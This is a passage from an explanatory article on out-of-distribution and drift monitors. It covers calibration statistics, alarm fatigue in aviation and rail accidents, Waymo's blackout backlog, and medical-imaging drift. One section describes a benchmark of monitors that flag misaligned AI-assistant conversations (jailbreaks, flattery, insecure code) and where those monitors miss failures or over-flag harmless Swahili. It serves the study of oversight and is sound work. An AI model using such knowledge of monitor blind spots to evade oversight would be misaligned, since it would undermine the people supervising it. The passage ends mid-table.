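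For each calibration trajectory, Seo and colleagues found the score that only 5% of its steps exceeded. They then applied the conformal rule to these scores with a second 5% target. On average over calibration sets, at least 95% of new ordinary trajectories will have no more than 5% of their steps above the resulting threshold.

A stricter version uses the highest score in each trajectory, so that at least 95% of ordinary trajectories raise no alarm. Seo and colleagues rejected it because noise in the scores pushed the threshold up and the filter missed more OOD steps. They set both targets to 10% when they tested their own version on a real robot arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower. If the filter checks 15 camera images a second, an ordinary one-minute attempt could contain 90 false alarms and still be within the limit.

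There is also little calibration data when it is counted by trajectory. Seo and colleagues had 500 trajectories for a simulated car, 100 for a simulated robot arm and 30 for a real robot arm. By the Beta result, there is a 5% chance in each case that the true share of ordinary trajectories over the limit exceeds 6.7% for the car (target 5%), 8.9% for the simulated arm (target 5%) and 19.5% for the real arm (target 10%).

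The filter's accuracy depended heavily on the threshold in the simulated car test. With the calibrated threshold, the filter recognised 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut recognition of unsafe states to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut recognition of safe states to 85%.

### Small samples also miss real drift

Sample size also limits how small a change a drift monitor can detect. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied this with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario. Their most sensitive monitor combined image features with a disease classifier's outputs. It used the maximum mean discrepancy to compare a recent sample with a reference sample of the same size, and flagged drift when the p-value was below 0.05.

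To create a known drift, the team replaced part of the recent sample with X-rays of men. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1, even when they replaced half of the recent images. With 4,000 images per sample, it fell below 0.05 only once they had replaced 40%. If about half of the patients are normally men, replacing 40% raises the share of men to about 70%.

The choice of measurement matters as well as the sample size. If the hospital counted the men in its records, a rise from 50% to 70% would stand out by more than six standard errors with 500 patients in each sample. The image monitor tests for any kind of change across hundreds of features, and a change in the sex ratio may hardly affect most of them. With 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in patients over 65 still had to reach 30% to be detected.

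Samples of only 500 images were enough for the monitor to detect one large change, the first wave of COVID-19, though with a delay. The disease caused an unusual pattern of lung damage, and fewer people came to hospital for other reasons. The classifier's AUROC hardly changed during this time, so a team that tracked only its overall performance would have missed the drift.

Kore and colleagues note that hospitals may have to choose between checking often and detecting small changes. The Ontario dataset grew by about 4,000 usable images a month, so this hospital system could run the more sensitive test monthly. A clinic that takes 20 chest X-rays a day would need 200 days to collect that many.

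## What do people and machines do when a monitor is often wrong?

When hazards are rare, even a well-calibrated monitor raises mostly false alarms, and a person or a fallback has to respond to each one. People tend to respond more slowly to a monitor that is often wrong, and sometimes they switch it off. An automatic fallback keeps responding however often the monitor is wrong, so every false alarm stops the system or hands over control.

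Most of the evidence comes from older warning systems, such as those for pilots and air traffic controllers. None of the experiments or accidents in this section involved an OOD monitor, so "false alarm" here means an alarm when the hazard it warns of is absent.

### Compliance and reliance

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond slowly to alarms, or to ignore them, after many false ones. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described it in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. Alarm fatigue is a loss of responsiveness caused by too many alarms, true or false. A monitor that raises one alarm a month, nearly always false, could cause the cry-wolf effect without alarm fatigue. Both can lead people to neglect or turn off automation that could help them, which Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called "disuse" in 1997.

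Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alarm sounds and reliance as the tendency to take no action while it is silent. For example, a driver complies with a collision alarm by braking when it sounds, and relies on it by watching the road less because no warning has sounded.

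In theory, compliance should depend on alarm precision, and reliance on how often an input is safe when the monitor is silent. These two rates can differ enormously. In the earlier example with 1 hazard in 1,000 inputs, nearly all alarms were false, but inputs that raised no alarm were almost always safe. A perfectly rational user of that monitor would therefore doubt every alarm and relax completely when there was none.

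### False alarms against misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge. The students pressed a key when the gauge's value left a safe range, which counted as a system failure. The gauge was hard to read, and the safe range changed with every trial.

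After some practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which included a failure. One group of eight students had no help. For the other three groups, a computer voice announced failures. The voice was always right for one group and made one kind of mistake for each of the other two. Both faulty versions were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%), and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

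| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The last column shows how well the students told failures from normal trials. If H is the share of failures they reported and F the share of normal trials they wrongly reported as failures, then

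d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

The students whose aid raised false alarms did worse on the gauge than the students with no aid, taking more than twice as long to respond and making more mistakes. The students whose aid missed failures did about as well as those with no aid.

Students kept responding to the aid despite its false alarms. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones. Those shares imply that they reported a failure on about 30% of normal trials, compared with 18% in the group whose aid missed failures and 7% in the group with a perfect aid. The false alarms therefore led to delays and false reports rather than missed failures.

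Some of the delay was sensible. Only 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were true, and the students could give just one answer per trial and could not take it back, so it made sense to check the gauge first. Checking still takes time. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 20 metres in the 1.5 seconds that separated this group from the group with a perfect aid. (The size of the delay is a little uncertain, because Dixon and colleagues also give an average of 1.69 seconds for what should be the same trials.)

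Reliance fell too, which is harder to explain. This aid never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Yet even before any alarm, they tracked the target worse than the group with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. One of several explanations Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole aid, even when it is silent.

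The students may also have been preparing for the next alarm. An alarm came on 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so they had good reason to look at the gauge beforehand. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because preparation should have made the students' answers faster, but they were slower.

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. Their gauge results support this, but the difference between the two groups in the tracking task was not statistically significant. Results from other experiments conflict on the second task. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, a drone simulation study with eye tracking by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the gauges and away from their other work. But in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect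 Alerting*, pilots complied less with cockpit traffic alerts as false alerts became more common, and did better at their other task. Ignoring alerts leaves pilots more attention for flying, but this is good only while the ignored alerts are false.

### Air traffic controllers

Professionals do not always show the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, studied radar records around 497 alerts warning working air traffic controllers that two aircraft were about to come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to respond late or fail to respond to true ones, and aircraft were no more likely to lose their required separation.

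These alerts had a precision of 53%, almost the same as the 56% in the students' experiment, so precision alone cannot explain the different results. A more likely reason is that controllers watch the aircraft themselves and use the alert as a backup. In many cases they had responded to the conflict before the alert appeared. But this was a comparison of facilities rather than an experiment, and the facilities may also differ in traffic and staffing.

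Many air traffic alerts are less precise than this. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at the facilities that handle aircraft between airports. Their estimate is based partly on how many alerts controllers responded to, so it could count real alerts that controllers ignored as nuisances. This makes it a poor test for the cry-wolf effect.

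*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a control system for West African upper airspace that raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. At about one a day, the alerts were too few to tire anyone, but a controller could work for months without seeing a true one. The absence of a cry-wolf effect at 53% precision is little evidence of how controllers respond when precision is below 1%.

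### Guam, 1997

Unlike laboratory experiments, accident reports can show how organisations respond to false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has documented three relevant cases.

In August 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar had a system to warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had disabled the system within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it produced too many nuisance warnings. It worked only in a one-mile-wide ring at the outer edge, about 4% of the area it was supposed to cover.

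The FAA meant this as a temporary fix. It took effect in February 1995, and a new software version in April 1996 kept the restriction. FAA inspectors noted the restriction in 1995 but listed it only as information, so nobody had to act, and their 1997 report did not mention it. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), an exhibit from the investigation, confirms that the change was intentional.

In a simulation after the crash, the original settings produced a warning 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded this would have been enough time for the radar controller to alert the tower, the tower to alert the crew, and the crew to climb.

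The disabled system contributed to the accident, but the NTSB mainly blamed the captain's poorly prepared and poorly flown approach and the other crew members' failure to correct it. Another warning might not have helped. The FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022), which reproduces the investigators' conclusions, records that the aircraft's own ground warning system sounded and the first officer called for abandoning the landing, but the captain did not react properly.

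Guam is a clear case of disuse. The FAA removed the warnings, so controllers did not have to learn to ignore them. Seventeen days after the crash, the FAA restored the system with adjusted settings, which still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day.

### Washington, 2009

In June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB traced the collision to faulty track circuits, the equipment that detects trains. Each circuit sends a signal through a section of rail, and a train's wheels divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. That day, one circuit indicated an empty track while a train was standing on it.

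The control centre had software to catch inconsistent reports from track circuits. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), it raised about 5,000 alarms a week for circuits that seemed to be wrongly reporting a train and about 3,000 for circuits that seemed to be missing one. That averages one alarm every 76 seconds. About 100 of the rail system's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms.

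The transit authority responded by classing these alarms as minor, and the software deleted any minor alarm that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. The software also had a rule for clearing "ghost" trains, which appeared on the screens when a faulty circuit flickered. If every sign of a train vanished for 30 seconds, the software removed the train from the display without an alarm. This rule cleared more than 1,000 ghosts a week, but it would also remove a real train that the circuits had stopped detecting.

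The investigators concluded that nobody could have expected the controllers to notice the coming collision among so many routine alarms, which is different from finding that a controller saw the decisive alarm and ignored it. The case shows how a large volume of alarms can lead an organisation to filter out the pattern that a dangerous failure produces. Repairing or replacing the worst 100 circuits would have removed most of the alarms without hiding anything.

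### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB report shows that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would step into the car's path.

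Uber's system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause, which it called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began.

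The pause probably did not decide the outcome. When it began, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. Without the pause, the car would have sounded its alert and begun to slow gently one second earlier. Even if it had started to brake as hard as its limits allowed, it would still have hit at about 30 to 35 miles an hour instead of 39, according to a rough calculation from the logged speeds.

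Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the operator had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show until about one second before the crash. Heavy Duty Trucking reports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The case is better evidence of how designers respond to false alarms than of the harm that response causes. A one-second check does little harm when a system recognises hazards five seconds ahead, but it uses up nearly all the available time when the system recognises them only 1.2 seconds ahead.

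### When the response is automatic

When a monitor triggers a fallback automatically, the disruption from a false alarm depends on what the fallback does. False alarms were very disruptive for the simulated car, which stopped for good after any alarm, and for the robot arms, which had to start again after every alarm.

Many automatic fallbacks still rely on a person. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that self-driving cars generally stop and send a request for remote help when their software can't determine what to do. The remote helpers then have to handle alarms from a whole fleet.

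Suppose each of 800 cars raises one false alarm an hour, the target rate that Xiong and colleagues mention for a collision monitor. The helpers would receive about 13 requests a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, seven people working without a break could answer them. With 20 helpers, the company could handle 40 requests a minute. If the requests were independent, the chance of more than 40 arriving in any minute would be below 1 in 100 million.

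Requests are not independent when all the cars meet the same unusual condition, so the average rate does not show how long the queue can get. If a power cut raised the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue would grow by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars would be waiting, and the next one to ask would wait five minutes for an answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog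 and added to congestion.

Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a later filing to California's regulator. Some lights went out as early as noon, and for hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops in which a car stood for at least two minutes and, by the regulator's definition, could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or others had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so not every stopped car was waiting for an answer at a dark signal.

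The delays also affected people outside the cars. Waymo told the regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a city hearing described by the SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so helpers who treat each car separately may clear one that is still blocked.

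Waymo does not explain what triggers a request, so it is unclear how closely the trigger resembles an OOD monitor. A dark traffic light is unusual, so the requests were not clearly false alarms, but a request was a nuisance alarm if the car's plan was already correct. Waymo has not published how often a helper's answer changed what the car did, and it says in its filing that only an expert review of each stop could show whether help was needed.

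Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The procedure had not kept up with the size of the fleet. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. With both changes, Waymo treats the requests as one event with a common cause instead of hundreds of separate ones.

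### How much of this applies to OOD monitors?

The laboratory results probably understate the effect of low precision. Half of the trials in the students' experiment contained a failure, and even for the aid that raised false alarms, 56% of alarms were correct. In the 1-in-1,000 example, an operator would have to check more than 50 alarms to find one hazard. No experiment described here tested people under those conditions, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess, but there is little reason to expect compliance to improve.

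OOD alarms are also harder to check. The students could read the gauge, and a controller can look at two aircraft on the radar, but an OOD alarm means only that an input had an unusual score. If the runway monitor of Dario and colleagues rejected a clean image, a pilot who looked at it would usually see an ordinary runway and could not tell from the image whether the network had located it correctly. With an independent measurement, such as a position from satellite navigation, the pilot could check the network's output.

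The students learned after every trial whether their answer had been right. Operators of an OOD monitor often get no such feedback, so they may never find out how precise its alarms are. They may keep trusting a poor monitor for months or give up on a good one after an unlucky first week.

For drift monitors, the accident reports are a better guide than the experiments. An engineer who gets a drift alarm every morning has hours to investigate it, so a delay of a second doesn't matter. The greater danger is that the engineer raises the threshold or mutes the alarm, as the FAA did in Guam, and nobody reviews the change later. A team can guard against this by recording every such change with an expiry date. To find out whether people still respond to alarms, the team can insert a few known OOD inputs into normal operation, with the fallback disconnected, and measure how long people take to react.

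## If the data really are unusual, is the alarm worth having?

An alarm can correctly identify unusual data and still be useless. For example, a monitor may reject a foggy image even though the model still locates the runway. This kind of nuisance alarm triggers the same fallback as a false alarm, and anyone who checks it finds nothing wrong with the model's answer. Better calibration does not remove nuisance alarms, because even a monitor that detected unusual data perfectly would raise them.

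### Judging monitors by the model's errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that designers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects the model's wrong answers, whether or not the data are unusual. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection. The scope depends on the model, so retraining the model changes what the monitor should reject.

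They argue, in part, that nobody can say exactly where OOD data begin. As they brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, a network's accuracy fell gradually from 93.7% to 37.9%. Any line between ordinary and OOD images in that series would be arbitrary. The model's errors are easier to define, because the labels show which answers are wrong.

These accuracies also show how well a perfect OOD detector would detect errors. Suppose the test contains equal numbers of original and brightened images, and the detector accepts every original and rejects every brightened one.

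| Brightness factor | Model's accuracy on brightened images | Share of alarms that are nuisance alarms | Share of model errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.4% | 80% | 76% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 55% | 88% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 38% | 91% |

The detector misses the errors on original images, 6.3% of which the network gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with two networks on each of 27 OOD datasets, 54 scenarios in all. The OOD images showed unfamiliar classes, had altered brightness, blur or resolution, or contained adversarial attacks (small deliberate changes that make a network fail). With unfamiliar classes, a simulated perfect OOD detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. With altered images and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

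The team then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on the test. A monitor that draws boxes around neuron values was clearly the most sensitive to model errors, but it did not stand out at detecting OOD data. A designer who chose a monitor from an OOD benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one for catching model errors.

They also improved the box monitor simply by leaving out training images that the model gets wrong. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but many of these were outliers that stretched the boxes. Without such images, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

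Guérin and colleagues concede that unfamiliar classes cause no nuisance alarms. A classifier with no class for frogs cannot label a frog correctly, so every alarm on a frog is justified. Their objection to OOD detection applies mainly to familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a runway in fog.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that the usual scores are poor at recognising OOD data. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

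A monitor that uses confidence scores raises an alarm on an ordinary image that could belong to either of two classes, because the model's confidence is low. That alarm is false if the monitor is meant to detect OOD data, but reasonable if it is meant to catch errors, since the model may well get an ambiguous image wrong.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a different definition of model scope, in which an input is in scope if it activates the internal features that the network's answers have been shown to depend on. A monitor can check this in flight without knowing the right answer, but it may reject an answer that happens to be right.

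### The case for precautionary alarms

Out-of-model-scope evaluation requires correct answers, which a labelled test set provides. In deployment, the correct answer may arrive months later or never. The test set also contains only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include. A hazard that nobody foresaw has no measured error rate, and the only warning may be that the input looks unlike the training data.

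Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, defend OOD alarms on similar grounds. Their runway monitor rejected nearly all mildly noisy images, even though the network read two-thirds of them correctly. They call this a precautionary principle and find it acceptable because such noise is rare.

If 1 image in 1,000 has mild noise, the monitor rejects about 0.7 correctly read noisy images for every 1,000 images it processes. On the ordinary test set, it rejected 150 correctly read images per 1,000. Nuisance alarms from noise would then make up less than half a percent of the correct answers lost to rejection.

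However, a condition that is rare overall can last for hours where it occurs. A failing camera adds noise to every image until someone replaces it, and fog can cover an airport all morning. During that time the monitor may reject almost every input, so a designer should also calculate how much availability the system loses on the affected flights alone.

Switching to the monitor of the model's internals would not solve this, because that monitor did badly on corrupted images. Dario and colleagues think this is because it depends on the network that the corruption disturbs. They recommend filtering out clearly unusual images with the OOD monitor first, then using the internals monitor on the rest.

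### Chest X-rays with changed features and unchanged outputs

Drift monitors can raise nuisance alarms on whole batches of data. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* using 30 artificial changes to chest X-rays. These covered ten types of change, including brightness, blur, noise and rotation, at three strengths each. Rotations, for example, ranged from 3 to 12 degrees. They used two public classifiers that estimate the probability of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

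Two monitors each compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. One used 64 numbers condensed from the 1,024 internal features that the classifier computes just before its answer. The other used only the classifier's five raw outputs. Both calculated the maximum mean discrepancy and raised an alarm when the p-value was below 0.05.

The feature monitor raised an alarm on 97% of the 60 combinations of classifier and change, and the output monitor on 52%. On clean batches, each monitor raised a false alarm on 1 of 30 for one classifier and 2 of 30 for the other. Two in 30 is compatible with a true rate from 0.8% to 22% per batch, so the monitors were not grossly oversensitive, but the test is too small to confirm the intended 5% rate.

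The 97% is not a nuisance alarm rate, because the study set no limit beyond which a loss of performance counts as harm. To create a change that was certainly harmless to the classifier, the team altered the features directly. The classifier's last layer converts features h into outputs z with a matrix of weights W and constants b:

z = Wh + b

Any change δ for which Wδ = 0 leaves every output the same. For example, if an output is the sum of two features, adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other doesn't change the output. The full classifiers have 18 outputs, including the five in the study, and their features can change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output.

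The team shifted the features in such a direction by three amounts in each classifier. The feature monitor detected all six shifts and the output monitor detected none. No output changed by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. The feature monitor's scores for the shifts fell within the range of its scores for the altered images, so the shifts were realistic in size.

Altering an image changes the outputs somewhat, but most of its effect on the features is also irrelevant to the answer. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the features had no effect on the five outputs.

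The feature monitor can miss shifts that the output monitor detects, so it is not simply a more sensitive version of it. In a follow-up with two other networks, the team deliberately shifted each network's outputs by three different amounts. The feature monitor missed all six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

Badea and colleagues then tested which signals predict how much a change harms the classifier. They fitted a simple formula to nine families of change on one classifier, then used it to predict the harm from the tenth family on the other classifier. They measured harm in several ways, including the loss of AUROC and changes in these three measures:

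- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, counted as 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent.
- Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies.

- F1 combines precision and detection rate for yes-or-no decisions at a fixed threshold.

The table gives the prediction error for three of the signals, divided by the error from always guessing the average harm. A value below 1 means the signal did better than guessing the average.

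| Signal | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average output probabilities | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Discrepancy in features | 1.11 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Discrepancy in output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The best signal depends on how a hospital uses the classifier. If doctors read the probabilities, calibration matters most, and the shift in average probabilities predicts it best. If the hospital only uses the classifier's output to sort its queue of X-rays, AUROC matters most, and the same shift predicts it worse than guessing.

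The discrepancy in output probabilities did not rank first on any of the four measures, but it beat guessing on all of them, so it may be a reasonable compromise. The team planned only the Brier comparison in advance, and the other three are exploratory.

Some alarms may even coincide with better calibration. Calibration error fell in 22 of the 60 combinations of classifier and change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) notes that its own monitor can also raise an alarm when a model becomes better calibrated.

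Both of the study's main classifiers performed poorly on these X-rays, with AUROCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the team had set in advance. The team kept them, disclosed the decision and made no claims about clinical safety. The two follow-up networks passed 0.75 and gave the same result when the team changed the networks' features but not their outputs. The image changes were artificial, so the alarm rates may differ for real changes in scanner, hospital or patient population.

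Badea and colleagues recommend matching the response to the kind of alarm. If only the features have changed, staff should check the scanner settings, the image processing and where the images came from. Before recalibrating or withdrawing the classifier, they should look for changed outputs or for later diagnoses that show it is performing worse.

Other researchers are trying to build monitors that ignore harmless changes from the start. *DriftGuard* (2026), on moderating toxic comments, combines general drift signals with signals of harmful content and model risk. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, its monitor resists raising alarms over shifts that do not worsen the model's performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's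 average loss has risen by more than a set tolerance.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows how well such a monitor can work without access to the right answers. Its detector, built for models that make predictions from tables of data, raised no alarm on most harmless shifts but did on some. In an artificial test, the researchers created a harmless shift by moving the data along the boundary between two classes. The detector rarely raised an alarm for a small move, but it did for larger ones. The researchers consider this remaining sensitivity a realistic limit for a monitor that uses only features.

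### Harmless conversations in an unfamiliar language

Monitors of language models can raise nuisance alarms on almost everything a particular group of users writes. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark for monitors that look for unsafe conversations between people and AI assistants.

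A common monitor of this kind is a guard model, a language model trained to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so it is hard to find a failure their training didn't cover. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations. They tested it on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including extreme flattery, insecure code and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules).

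They then added an OOD detector, which measured the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal features and those of safe training conversations. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x)

where λ sets the weight of the OOD detector. The team chose the largest λ that did not reduce the detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They set each threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate per conversation on ordinary safe data.

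Nuisance alarms were counted on 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The table gives results for one base model, Gemma 2 9B. Recall is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags, and perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

| Monitor | Average recall on unseen failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
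| Guard model + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector raised recall by six percentage points, but the monitor then flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation. It flagged only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code, which were both unsafe and unlike the training data. Perplexity gave about 70% of the gain in recall with one-ninth as many alarms on Swahili.

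A designer could get a similar gain without an OOD detector by setting the guard model's false alarm rate to 2%. At that rate, the guard model alone had a recall of 44.1%, almost the same as the combined monitor at 1%. If the guard model still flagged no harmless Swahili at 2%, it would raise fewer alarms overall than the combined monitor whenever more than about 1% of conversations resembled the Swahili set. The comparison is rough because the paper gives another recall figure, 43.1%, for the combined monitor at 1%.

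The benefit of the Mahalanobis detector also varied with the base model, from 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points across six models.

If an alarm blocks the assistant's reply, Swahili speakers lose almost the whole service while other users lose about 1% of their safe conversations. An overall false alarm rate would hide this if few users wrote in Swahili.

### What the Swahili repair requires

Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data. The share of harmless Swahili conversations it flagged fell to 7.6%, and its average recall on the seven kinds of failure stayed the same.

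So few examples probably had such a large effect because they changed the covariance matrix. Suppose 40,000 ordinary conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction of feature space, and Swahili conversations lie 200 standard deviations away in that direction. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the 40,000 raises the variance to about 21. The squared distance of a new Swahili conversation then falls from 40,000 to about 1,900.

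The squared distance of a harmful Swahili conversation would fall in the same way. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the unchanged recall does not show whether the repaired monitor would catch them. The guard model's 0% rate on harmless Swahili also does not show that it can recognise harmful Swahili.

Someone also has to notice the group before anyone can repair the monitor. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, including 100 harmless ones in Swahili, and nearly all the rest are ordinary. The monitor would raise about 98 alarms on the Swahili conversations and 10,000 on the others. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen alarms a day would see about one in Swahili, and would need three weeks to collect 20.

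Sorting alarms by language would reveal the problem on the first day, but only if the team thinks of language as a possible cause. Other harmless groups, such as users with an unusual profession, may be harder to spot.

A person who reads Swahili then has to check that the conversations are harmless. If a harmful one is missed, the team may train the detector to accept similar attacks. Feng and colleagues write that developers can remove such alarms very easily once they have verified that the conversations are benign, but the checking may take more work than the removal. Their test also covers only one group, and the repaired monitor still flags that group at more than seven times the target rate for ordinary data.

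### Predicting the safety violation itself

Even a wrong answer from a model does not always cause harm. A car that briefly misjudges its distance from a wall may still turn in time. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) therefore predict whether the whole system will break a stated safety rule.

They first show why unusual data are a poor guide, using a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. If θ is the pole's angle and x the cart's position, the safety margin is the lowest value over those steps of

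min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|)

A positive margin means the system obeys the rule. If the pole leans by at most 9 degrees and the cart moves at most 1 unit from the centre, the margin is 1.4. The team changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the movements differed greatly from those in training but the margin stayed high, so an OOD monitor would have raised nuisance alarms.

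Lin and colleagues then built a monitor for two simulated cars. It predicts a car's next five positions from its last five and calculates by how much the car's distance from obstacles will exceed a minimum. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

The allowance adapts during use, through a method called adaptive conformal prediction. After each step t, the monitor updates a working error level δₜ:

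δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target share of prediction errors that exceed the allowance, eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded it and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts. A lower δₜ gives a larger allowance. The team used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, so each error that exceeds the allowance lowers δₜ by 0.0045, and every other step raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance when one step in ten has an error that exceeds the allowance.

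This guarantee holds however the data change, but only on average over a long period, so the errors could still cluster at the sharpest corner of the track.

The monitor also saves the movements it predicted badly, and the team uses them to train additional predictors. The table shows results for a small car with five of its 21 laser distance readings missing, and for a race car that shared a track with up to five other cars after training there with one.

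| Test | Method | Violations predicted | Alarms followed by a violation | Average warning (maximum 5 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
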